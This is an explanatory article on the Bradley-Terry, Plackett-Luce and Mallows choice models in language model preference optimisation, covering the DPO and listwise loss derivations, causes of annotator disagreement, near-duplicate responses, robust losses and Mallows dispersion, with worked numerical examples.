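# Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and Mallows models in language model preference optimisation, and the role of dispersion

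## How do human preferences become a training objective?

After a large language model has learned to predict text, preference optimisation trains it to make better responses more probable, using judgments about which of several responses to the same prompt is better. These judgments are not numbers, so training on them requires a statistical model of choice, which is a formula for the probability that a person prefers one response to another or ranks several responses in a given order. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which covers pairs. The Plackett-Luce and Mallows models cover whole rankings. Plackett-Luce builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the next best item, while Mallows treats rankings as scattered around a consensus. The choice of statistical model determines the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, and therefore affects what the language model learns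 when judgments conflict.

### Prompts, responses and forms of feedback

A prompt, x, is the text a user gives the model, and a response, y, is the text the model returns. The model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the token probabilities. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, call a model viewed this way a policy, the standard name, which comes from reinforcement learning. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it was before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

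Annotators, who may be hired workers, users or other AI models, can choose the better of two responses, pick the best from a larger set, list the top k in order, or rank the whole set. Tang and Feng (2025) point out in *Beyond Pairwise* that developers usually reduce the richer forms of feedback to pairs. In many academic studies, a scoring model rates several responses and the researchers keep only the highest and the lowest. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt are far from independent, and when the researchers shuffled all comparisons into one dataset, their model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore kept the pairs from each prompt together in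 one training step.

### The Bradley-Terry model and maximum likelihood

Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 as a way of rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to the history in Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Applied to language models, it gives each response a score r(x, y), and the probability of a preference depends on the difference between two scores:

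P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 5 gives 99.3%. The score difference is the logarithm of the odds. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

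One of the derivations that Hamilton and colleagues collect starts from the requirement that odds multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, they must also prefer A to C at 6 to 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of preference learning, lists cycles as one violation of this requirement: people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute dominates each comparison.

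The scores are unknown and are usually estimated by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the annotators' labels most probable. Suppose ten people compare two responses and seven choose the first. If the first response's score is higher by d, the probability of that outcome is proportional to σ(d)⁷ × σ(−d)³, which is largest when σ(d) = 0.7, or d = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Products of thousands of probabilities are awkward to compute, so in practice one adds up their logarithms instead. Reversing the sign of this sum gives a loss to minimise, to which each label contributes −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one).

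If all ten people had chosen the first response, no finite d would be best, because a larger one would always fit slightly better. For the estimates to be finite, Hamilton and colleagues require that, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other at least once. Preference datasets for language models seldom meet that condition within a single prompt. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, sent most comparisons to only one contractor to save money. In practice, the scores stay finite because a single neural network has to produce all of them and training stops after a limited number of steps.

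### The reward-model route

The older way to train a policy from preference labels uses a separate reward model. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, used this method to build InstructGPT. They took a fine-tuned language model, replaced its last layer so that it produced a single number r(x, y), and fitted that number to rankings on about 33,000 prompts with the loss above. The resulting reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable.

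Without some restraint the policy would drift towards text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or would collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

maximise: (average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference policy are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this difference, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy it started from.

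### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO is derived using a short piece of algebra.

Fix a prompt and take the reward r as given. Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so together they are the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

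π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of π_opt, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_opt, which reweights the reference policy towards responses with high reward, and does so more strongly when β is small.

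As a recipe this is useless, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward is more fruitful:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same in both and cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the optimal policy and the reference policy. Replace the optimal policy with the policy in training, π_θ, apply maximum likelihood to the labels, and the result is the DPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

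loss = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. Δ, the log-ratio gap, is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is called the implicit reward of a response because it replaces the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, an implicit reward can match any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy, so writing rewards this way loses no generality.

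The loss has no separate penalty term, and β is now inside the sigmoid, where it sets how far the policy must move to represent a preference of a given strength. A predicted preference of 88% requires βΔ = 2, so the log-ratio gap Δ must be 20 at β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, and 4 at β = 0.5, their value for summarisation.

Bradley-Terry enters the derivation only at the step where the normaliser cancels. Replacing it there with another choice model gives a different loss. Tang and Feng build a general method on this, in which any choice model can replace Bradley-Terry if it depends on responses only through their rewards and has a tractable likelihood.

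### One pair with numbers

A prompt in one public dataset asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Suppose an annotator prefers the shorter one and the log-probabilities, invented for illustration, are as follows.

| Response | Log-probability, reference policy | Log-probability, policy in training | Change | Implicit reward at β = 0.1 |
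|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (preferred) | −60 | −57 | +3 | 0.3 |
| Long (rejected) | −310 | −314 | −4 | −0.4 |

The log-ratio gap is 3 − (−4) = 7, so βΔ = 0.7. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the short response is σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67, and the loss is −log 0.67 ≈ 0.40. At the start of training, when the policy and reference policy were the same, the gap was 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.69. The long response has a far lower log-probability under both policies because it is long, but the loss depends only on how much each response's log-probability has changed from the reference. The loss therefore does not guarantee that the preferred response gains probability. If the two log-probabilities had fallen to −65 and −322, the changes would be −5 and −12, and the gap would still be 7.

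The gradient of the loss determines how much each label changes the policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that it raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with both changes multiplied by a weight of β × σ(−βΔ). Here the weight is about 0.033, down from 0.05 at the start of training, so a pair that the policy already orders correctly has less influence. In their experiments, a cruder method without such a weight produced meaningless text on summarisation.

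If a second annotator prefers the long answer, the loss for that label is −log σ(−0.7) ≈ 1.10 and the weight is 0.067. The resulting update is about twice as large as the one from the original label and moves the policy in the opposite direction. If 60% of all labels on this pair favour the short answer, the opposing updates cancel when σ(βΔ) = 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference βΔ of about 0.41 and a log-ratio gap Δ of about 4.

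### Three reasons for mixed labels

Splits of this kind are common. The labelers in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early study in which people compared four responses at once. Even its authors agreed with one another on only about 60% of comparisons, where random picking would give 25%. At least three different situations can produce the same agreement rate, so you can't tell from the rate alone why the labels differ.

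The same person may judge the same pair of responses differently on different occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that some apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals answering inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, connect this to sixty years of survey research, in which respondents often answer questions without having an opinion or form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data on harmfulness, the majority verdict flipped for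 18.6% of prompts.

Sometimes the responses are nearly equal in quality. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had annotators compare machine-generated research ideas and allowed ties. The annotators agreed exactly on only 44.0% of comparisons, but they contradicted each other on only 10.0%, so most mismatches were between a tie and a preference. Without a tie option, many of those ties would have become nearly random choices. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI judges. When two responses have almost equal scores, Bradley-Terry predicts the noise that makes a judge reverse its verdict from one run to the next.

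Finally, people may want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, the source of the necklace example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. They found opposed preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, after setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. From a hand-checked sample, they attribute over 75% of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Differences over length alone figured in 38% and 44% of the sampled cases in the two datasets. Errors in the responses figured in 14% and 24%, so mistakes that some annotators miss are a cause of disagreement, but not the main one.

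Bradley-Terry reduces the labels on a pair of responses to one number, so it cannot distinguish between populations that produce the same split. Suppose a pair receives 100 labels, 60 for A and 40 for B. Three hypothetical populations could have produced them. In the first, every annotator is unsure and picks A with probability 0.6 each time. In the second, 80 people see no difference and toss a coin, while 20 see that A is better. In the third, 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B.

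| Population | Fitted score difference | Same answer when asked again | Ties, if the form allows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0.41 | 52% | 0% |
| Responses nearly equal | 0.41 | 60% | 80% |
| People want different things | 0.41 | 100% | 0% |

The fitted difference is log(60/40) in every row, and the DPO loss has its minimum at the same log-ratio gap. The last two columns would distinguish the populations, but an ordinary preference dataset contains neither. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes the general point that these meanings of disagreement are not identifiable from anonymous two-way labels alone. A better estimator cannot help, because the data don't contain the information needed. The paper examines the remedies in the table, which are repeat labels from the same annotator and the option to abstain. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a related result, that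 pairwise labels cannot recover the mix of preferences in a varied population, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

Recording who gave each label is a partial remedy. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a variant of Bradley-Terry that multiplies the score difference by a reliability factor for each annotator, so that erratic annotators count for less. But all annotators still share the same scores. Someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that mostly prefers long ones will fit those scores badly and can end up with a low factor, much like someone who clicks at random.

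In practice, the predicted difference on a contested pair may still be large. Developers often take a majority vote before training, which discards the minority's labels. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority votes and, separately, on every individual label. Both kinds of model predicted differences about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. A network that has to generalise across prompts need not reproduce the split between annotators on any particular prompt.

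Bradley-Terry does reflect agreement, since a 95 to 5 split calls for a larger score difference than a 60 to 40 split. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) object in *MallowsPO* that it ignores how agreement varies between prompts, and contrast the sum 1 + 1 with the question of the best American city to live in. The objection is sound if it means that the score difference has to express both how much better a response is and how widely people share that view. The only other number in the DPO loss is β, which is the same for every prompt. The Mallows model has a separate parameter for the spread of rankings, though that parameter may not measure how far people agree.

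## How does the Plackett-Luce model learn from rankings?

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of any length. Each response still has one score, and a ranking is a series of choices. An annotator picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At every step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to its exponentiated score. If r₁ is the score of the response in first place, r₂ the score of the one in second place and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

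P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K | x) = ∏ᵢ exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K))

where the product runs over the places i = 1 to K. With two responses, only the first choice matters. Its probability is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), which equals σ(r₁ − r₂), the Bradley-Terry formula.

The same probabilities also arise from adding random amounts to the scores, which *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with recipes. For each person, a recipe's total is its score, which represents its general desirability, plus a random amount for personal taste. The person picks the recipe with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail and a standard deviation of about 1.28), the choice probabilities are exactly those of Plackett-Luce, and sorting all the totals gives the full ranking. The difference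 between two Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the sigmoid, so two items again give Bradley-Terry. The random part can stand for differences between people or for one person's inconsistency.

### The scale of the scores sets the spread

If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability that A comes first is e² / (e² + e + 1) ≈ 0.67. The probability that B then beats C is e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73, so the full order A, B, C has a probability of about 0.49. Doubling all three scores makes this order more probable and halving them makes it less probable, but it remains the most likely order in both cases.

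| Ranking | Scores 1, 0.5, 0 | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 4, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 31.5% | 48.6% | 76.3% |
| B, A, C | 22.5% | 21.6% | 11.5% |
| A, C, B | 19.1% | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| C, A, B | 11.6% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| B, C, A | 8.3% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| C, B, A | 7.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

As the scores shrink towards zero, all six rankings become equally likely, and as they grow, nearly everyone gives the same ranking. Plackett-Luce has no dispersion parameter like that of a Mallows model, because the scale of the scores already sets how much the rankings vary. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) notes that one could divide every score by a temperature, but sets it to 1. Rankings alone could not determine the temperature, since scores of 4, 2 and 0 at a temperature of 2 give the same probabilities as scores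 of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1.

The spread can differ between prompts and within one ranking. Scores of 5, 0.1 and 0 describe a population in which 98.6% agree on the best response and are split almost evenly on the order of the other two. But the model can represent closer agreement only by widening the gaps between scores. In DPO the scores are implicit rewards, so representing closer agreement requires a policy further from the reference policy.

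### The listwise DPO loss

The derivation follows the one for pairs. Write gᵢ for the implicit reward of the response in place i. The full reward is then rᵢ = gᵢ + β log Z(x), with the same normaliser Z(x) as before. Substituting this into the choice at place i gives

exp(gᵢ + β log Z(x)) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ + β log Z(x)) = Z(x)^β exp(gᵢ) / (Z(x)^β Σⱼ exp(gⱼ))

where j runs over the responses still available, from i to K. The factor Z(x)^β appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. It does so at every stage, because all the responses answer the same prompt. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, call the resulting method PL-DPO. Its loss for one ranking is

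loss = −Σᵢ log( exp(gᵢ) / (exp(gᵢ) + … + exp(g_K)) )

For K = 2 this is the ordinary DPO loss.

At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, so the six possible rankings of three responses are equally likely and the loss is log 6 ≈ 1.79. The first stage pushes the top response's implicit reward up with a weight of 2/3 and each of the others down with a weight of 1/3. The second stage pushes the middle response up by 1/2 and the last one down by 1/2. The total pushes are +0.67 for the top response, +0.17 for the middle one and −0.83 for the last. A DPO update that used only the best and worst responses would not directly push the middle one.

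If annotators choose only the best response, the loss keeps just the first stage:

loss = −log( exp(g_best) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ) )

Economists call this choice model the multinomial logit. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the single-best loss to train models on instructions with many requirements. For each instruction, they generate one response that meets all the requirements and several that ignore or violate requirements such as tone. They have no reason to rank the failures, and the loss doesn't require them to. They also show that the loss is equivalent to InfoNCE, a standard loss in contrastive learning, which trains a model to pick the right item from among distractors.

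Top-k feedback falls between a single best choice and a full ranking. If annotators rank their three favourites out of nine, the loss keeps the first three stages. The six remaining responses appear in the denominators, but their order has no effect. Tang and Feng derive the single-best and top-k losses from the same likelihood.

### Whole rankings or pairs?

OpenAI split its rankings into pairs when it trained InstructGPT. This is legitimate under Plackett-Luce because the probability that one response ranks above another is the logistic function σ of their score difference, whatever else is in the list, so each pair on its own carries correct information about the scores. The mistake is to treat the pairs as independent. If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, three independent comparisons would produce a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, or the reverse) about 13% of the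 time, but no ranking can contain a cycle. Statisticians call the product of the pair probabilities a composite likelihood, and Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, describe it as inherently less efficient than the joint likelihood of the ranking.

Zhu and colleagues make this precise for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. Both estimators converge on the true scores as the data grow, but the whole-ranking estimator has the smaller asymptotic variance. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, it had a lower error for lists of four responses, and its advantage was larger for lists of nine. Their finite-sample guarantee, however, is weaker for whole rankings and worsens with longer lists, which they attribute to a loose proof.

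The practical advantage of training on whole rankings looks small. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, had a language model degrade good video captions by adding one error at a time, which produced rankings with a known order. They trained two vision-language models with the whole-ranking loss, with DPO on the top two captions, and with a loss that prefers the first caption to all the others but ignores the order of the others. The whole-ranking loss had the highest or joint highest score on every measure. On one dataset, an AI judge gave one model's captions 7.67 out of 10 for relevance when it was trained with the whole-ranking loss, and 7.57 when it was trained with either alternative. The third loss used the same captions as the whole-ranking loss, so the small gain over it must come from their order.

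These rankings were unusually clean because each caption contained all the errors of the one before. The statistical argument also assumes that people rank according to Plackett-Luce. If they don't, the estimator that is more efficient under that model can be less accurate than the other.

### Near-duplicate responses

Under Plackett-Luce, the odds of choosing one response over another are exp(r_a) / exp(r_b). These odds don't depend on any other response's score, so they stay the same whatever else the annotator can choose. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Xu and colleagues show why it fails for text. Suppose people are equally likely to favour dogs or cats, and a list of guesses at someone's favourite pet contains "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" should leave "dog" with half the choices, but the model predicts a third for each word. It draws separate Gumbel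 noise, representing the annotator's taste, for "cat" and "feline", although anyone who likes one guess would like the other.

The error can reverse the preference a model learns. Suppose 60% of annotators want an informative answer and 40% a concise one, and each list contains two nearly identical informative answers and one concise answer. The majority splits its votes evenly, so the informative answers get 30% each and the concise one gets 40%. The single-best loss fits these shares by scoring the concise answer log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 higher than either informative answer, even though most annotators prefer an informative one.

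Xu and colleagues reproduced this with a reward model. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, took short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4, and simulated annotators who wanted an informative answer 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases when trained on pairs, but in less than half when trained on lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The experiment covers one question and no human annotators, but the cause is clear. Dividing 70% of the votes among three informative answers gives each about 23%, less than the 30% for the single short answer.

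A good starting policy can make this worse. In a simulation by the same researchers, 60% of people prefer one type of response, and the starting policy already produces it 80% of the time. In lists of four that contain both types, about 66% of the responses are of the popular type, which is more than the 60% of people who prefer it. Training on larger lists therefore led to policies that consistently produced the unpopular type.

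The form of the feedback affects the result, as shown by fitting the model in three ways to the population with two informative answers and one concise answer. The calculation assumes that annotators order the two informative answers, which are duplicates, at random.

| Loss | Score advantage of an informative answer | Implied share who prefer it to the concise one |
|---|---|---|
| Single best | −0.29 | 43% |
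| All pairs | 0.41 | 60% |
| Whole ranking | 0.69 | 67% |

Fitting the model to whole rankings gives the right winner but exaggerates its lead, because each majority annotator passes over the concise answer twice, once for each duplicate, while each minority annotator picks it only once. Only splitting the rankings into pairs, which is statistically inefficient, recovers the true 60%.

Using pairs does not fully solve the problem, because a fitted score still depends on which other responses are in the dataset and how often the response beats them. Suppose 51% of people rank three responses B, R, G and 49% rank them R, G, B. If only B and R are compared, B wins narrowly. If G is added and each pair is compared equally often, R gets the highest score, because it wins 49% of the time against B and always against G. In a simulation of this kind of reversal, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*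 (2025) reports that a policy trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) almost never produced R when there were two options and almost always did when there were three. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives cases in which near-duplicate responses distort standard RLHF.

### Responses that divide opinion

A related assumption appears in the Cox proportional hazards model, introduced in 1972 and used in medical statistics to describe how long patients survive. A patient's hazard is the risk of dying at a given moment, having survived until then, and the model assumes that one patient's hazard is a constant multiple of another's at all times. When a death occurs, the probability that a particular patient is the one who died is that patient's exponentiated score divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of everyone alive just before the death. *Preference Models assume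 Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) points out that the product of these probabilities has the same form as the Plackett-Luce likelihood. Being picked for the next place in the ranking corresponds to dying, and the responses not yet picked correspond to the surviving patients.

The constant-ratio assumption therefore applies to Plackett-Luce too. Nagpal argues that it fails on polarising topics, where one response may get many top and many bottom ratings while another gets middling ratings from everyone. The concise answer above is an example, since 40% of annotators rank it first, 60% rank it last and nobody ranks it second. The best-fitting Plackett-Luce model puts it first 20% of the time, second 27% and last 53%. No set of three scores can match the actual pattern, because finite scores give every ranking a nonzero probability. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models, with separate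 scores for each group, could come much closer.

### Preferences close to certainty

Even if the model is right, near-unanimous preferences make its predictions fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, ask how far a small error in one learned probability changes another. Suppose people prefer response A to C with probability 0.99, and C to B with probability 0.02. Odds multiply along a chain, so Bradley-Terry implies that they prefer A to B with a probability of about 0.67. Now suppose that two training runs learn slightly different values for the first preference, 0.9801 and 0.9999. The implied preference for A over B becomes 50% in one and 99.5% in the other. (Xu and Kankanhalli give 96% for the second, but their formula yields 99.5%.)

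This happens because scores grow rapidly as probabilities approach 1. The two learned values correspond to score differences of 3.9 and 9.2, yet the loss on a label that favours A differs by only 0.02. Training therefore does little to determine the scale of the scores. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that Plackett-Luce models of longer rankings have a similar sensitivity. The scale also represents agreement, so it is least reliable where agreement is greatest.

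### Protection against wrong rankings

Wu and colleagues modify the listwise loss to allow for mistaken labels. They let an imaginary adversary move a fraction ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other and then minimise the worst resulting loss. This worst case has a simple form:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on the observed ranking + ρ × loss on the worst ranking

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking is always the reverse of the model's current order. Sorting the implicit rewards from lowest to highest therefore finds it without checking every possible order, of which there are 362,880 for nine responses.

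The extra term also limits the scale of the scores, because widening the gaps between them eventually raises the loss on a single ranking. For an observed ranking of A, B, C and ρ = 0.05, increasing the scores from 2, 1, 0 to 4, 2, 0 and then 8, 4, 0 lowers the ordinary loss from 0.72 to 0.27 to 0.04. The robust loss falls from 0.87 to 0.57, then rises to 0.64.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt, and corrupted some of the training rankings. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the trained models ordered responses on clean data. It is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random order. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, the larger of two models in the main comparison.

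| Training rankings | DPO on pairs | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong response first in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response first in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The smaller radius slightly reduces performance on clean labels and helps most when every ranking has the wrong response on top, though all methods do badly in that case. With the larger radius, the robust loss does worse than ordinary Plackett-Luce in every row, so the choice of ρ matters. On the smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, whole rankings had no advantage over pairs when labels were clean (0.288 against 0.298).

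In a second experiment, the policy generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained Qwen3-8B's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. It favoured the model's answers in 25.0% of cases after ordinary training on pairs and 23.8% after ordinary training on lists of four. With the robust term (ρ = 0.05), these figures rose to 27.7% and 28.9%. Most of the improvement came from the robust term, and longer lists helped only when it was present.

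## What is a Mallows model, and what does its dispersion parameter measure?

A Mallows model describes how the rankings in a population scatter around a consensus. It has a central ranking, which is the most probable one, and a dispersion parameter φ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how widely the other rankings spread. Plackett-Luce uses its scores for both purposes. A Mallows model has no scores, and the probability of a ranking depends only on how far it is from the central one:

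P(ranking) = φ^d / Z

Here d is the distance between the two rankings, and Z is the sum of φ^d over all rankings. Each extra unit of distance multiplies the probability by φ, so at φ = 0.5 a ranking at distance 3 is one eighth as likely as the central ranking. As φ approaches 0, nearly everyone gives the central ranking, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. For language models, Chen and colleagues let the central ranking and φ vary from prompt to prompt, as do Tang and Feng.

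### Three distances

The Kendall distance is the number of pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite order. The Spearman distance is the sum of the squared differences between each item's positions in the two rankings. The reverse-major-index distance comes from *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (Feng and Tang, 2022) and considers only pairs of items that are next to each other in the observed ranking. For each such pair that the central ranking puts in the opposite order, it adds the number of items below the upper item of the pair in the observed ranking.

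Suppose the central ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4 and someone ranks the items 4, 2, 1, 3. Four pairs are in the wrong order (4 and 2, 4 and 1, 4 and 3, 2 and 1), so the Kendall distance is 4. The Spearman distance, which sums the squared differences in position, is 9 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 14. The reverse major index looks only at adjacent pairs in the wrong order and, for each one, counts the items below the pair's upper item. Those pairs are 4 and 2, with three items below 4, and 2 and 1, with two items below 2, so the index is 3 + 2 = 5.

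With three items and a central ranking of A, B, C, the distances and the resulting probabilities at φ = 0.5 are as follows.

| Ranking | Kendall distance | Probability | Spearman distance | Probability | Reverse major index | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.381 | 0 | 0.651 | 0 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.190 | 2 | 0.163 | 1 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.190 | 2 | 0.163 | 2 | 0.095 |
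| B, C, A | 2 | 0.095 | 6 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.190 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.095 | 6 | 0.010 | 2 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.048 | 8 | 0.003 | 3 | 0.048 |

(The main text of Chen and colleagues' paper gives the last Spearman distance as 4, but this is a slip, and their appendix has the correct value of 8.)

At the same φ, 38% of people give the central ranking in the Kendall version and 65% in the Spearman version. The Spearman figure falls to 38% only when φ rises to about 0.76. A value of φ therefore means little unless the reader also knows which distance the model uses.

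The choice of distance also affects which rankings count as close to the central ranking. Chen and colleagues compare the rankings BADC and ACDB with a central ranking of ABCD. Both have a Kendall distance of 2, so the Kendall version of the model makes them equally likely. Their Spearman distances are 4 and 6, which makes BADC more likely, while their reverse major index distances are 4 and 1, which makes ACDB more likely.

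According to *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024), Persi Diaconis favoured the Kendall distance in 1988 partly because it is easy to interpret and compute. The paper adds that other distances may suit particular data better. Feng and Tang argue that disagreement about the top of a list matters more to people than disagreement about the bottom, and their distance, the reverse major index, gives it more weight. But the index compares only adjacent items, so in a list of nine it oddly assigns a distance of 8 to exchanging the top two items and only 1 to moving the best item to last place. The Kendall distances for these changes are 1 and 8, respectively. The reverse major index is also asymmetric: B, C, A is at distance 1 from a central ranking of A, B, C, but A, B, C is at distance 2 from a central ranking of B, C, A.

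### Origins in pairwise comparison

Mallows derived his model in 1957 from an idea about pairwise choices that statisticians credit to Bernard Babington Smith. *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (Marden, 2017) describes the idea. A person compares every pair of items separately, and starts again if the answers contain a cycle, until they form a consistent ranking.

This general model needs a probability for every pair, and Mallows simplified it in two ways. If every pair has the same probability of coming out in the central order, the model becomes the Kendall version. If the log-odds for a pair are proportional to the gap between the two items' central ranks, it becomes the Spearman version. This second rule is a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, and Hamilton and colleagues also derive a formal equivalence between the Spearman version and Bradley-Terry. *Mallows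 Ranking Models* (2018) credits Diaconis with the general form, which allows any suitable distance in place of Kendall's or Spearman's.

Marden warns that the probability that one item beats another in a single comparison differs from the probability that it ends up above the other in the finished ranking. For example, suppose the central order is A, B, C and each comparison agrees with it with probability 2/3. About 22% of attempts then produce a cycle. Cycles in which C beats A are twice as common as cycles in which A beats C, so discarding all cycles raises the probability that A is above C from 67% to 76%.

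In the Spearman version at φ = 0.5, the single-comparison probabilities are 0.800 for neighbours in the central ranking and 0.941 for items two places apart. The corresponding probabilities in finished rankings of three items are 0.824 and 0.977. Chen and colleagues build their Spearman loss on the single-comparison rule, which they acknowledge is inconsistent with the ranking distribution. They start from the finished-ranking probabilities for their Kendall loss.

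### Probabilities for pairs

To train on pairs, one needs the probability that one response ranks above another. For neighbours in the Kendall version it follows from a short argument. Take any ranking and exchange A and B, which are neighbours in the central ranking. Every other item is either above both of them in the central ranking or below both, so the exchange changes the distance by exactly 1. All rankings therefore fall into couples that differ only in the order of A and B, and in each couple the ranking with A above B is 1/φ times as likely as the other. It follows that

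P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + φ)

φ is the odds that two neighbours are reversed. *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (2025) describes it as the probability of an inversion, but that can't be literally right, because at φ = 1 neighbours are reversed only half the time.

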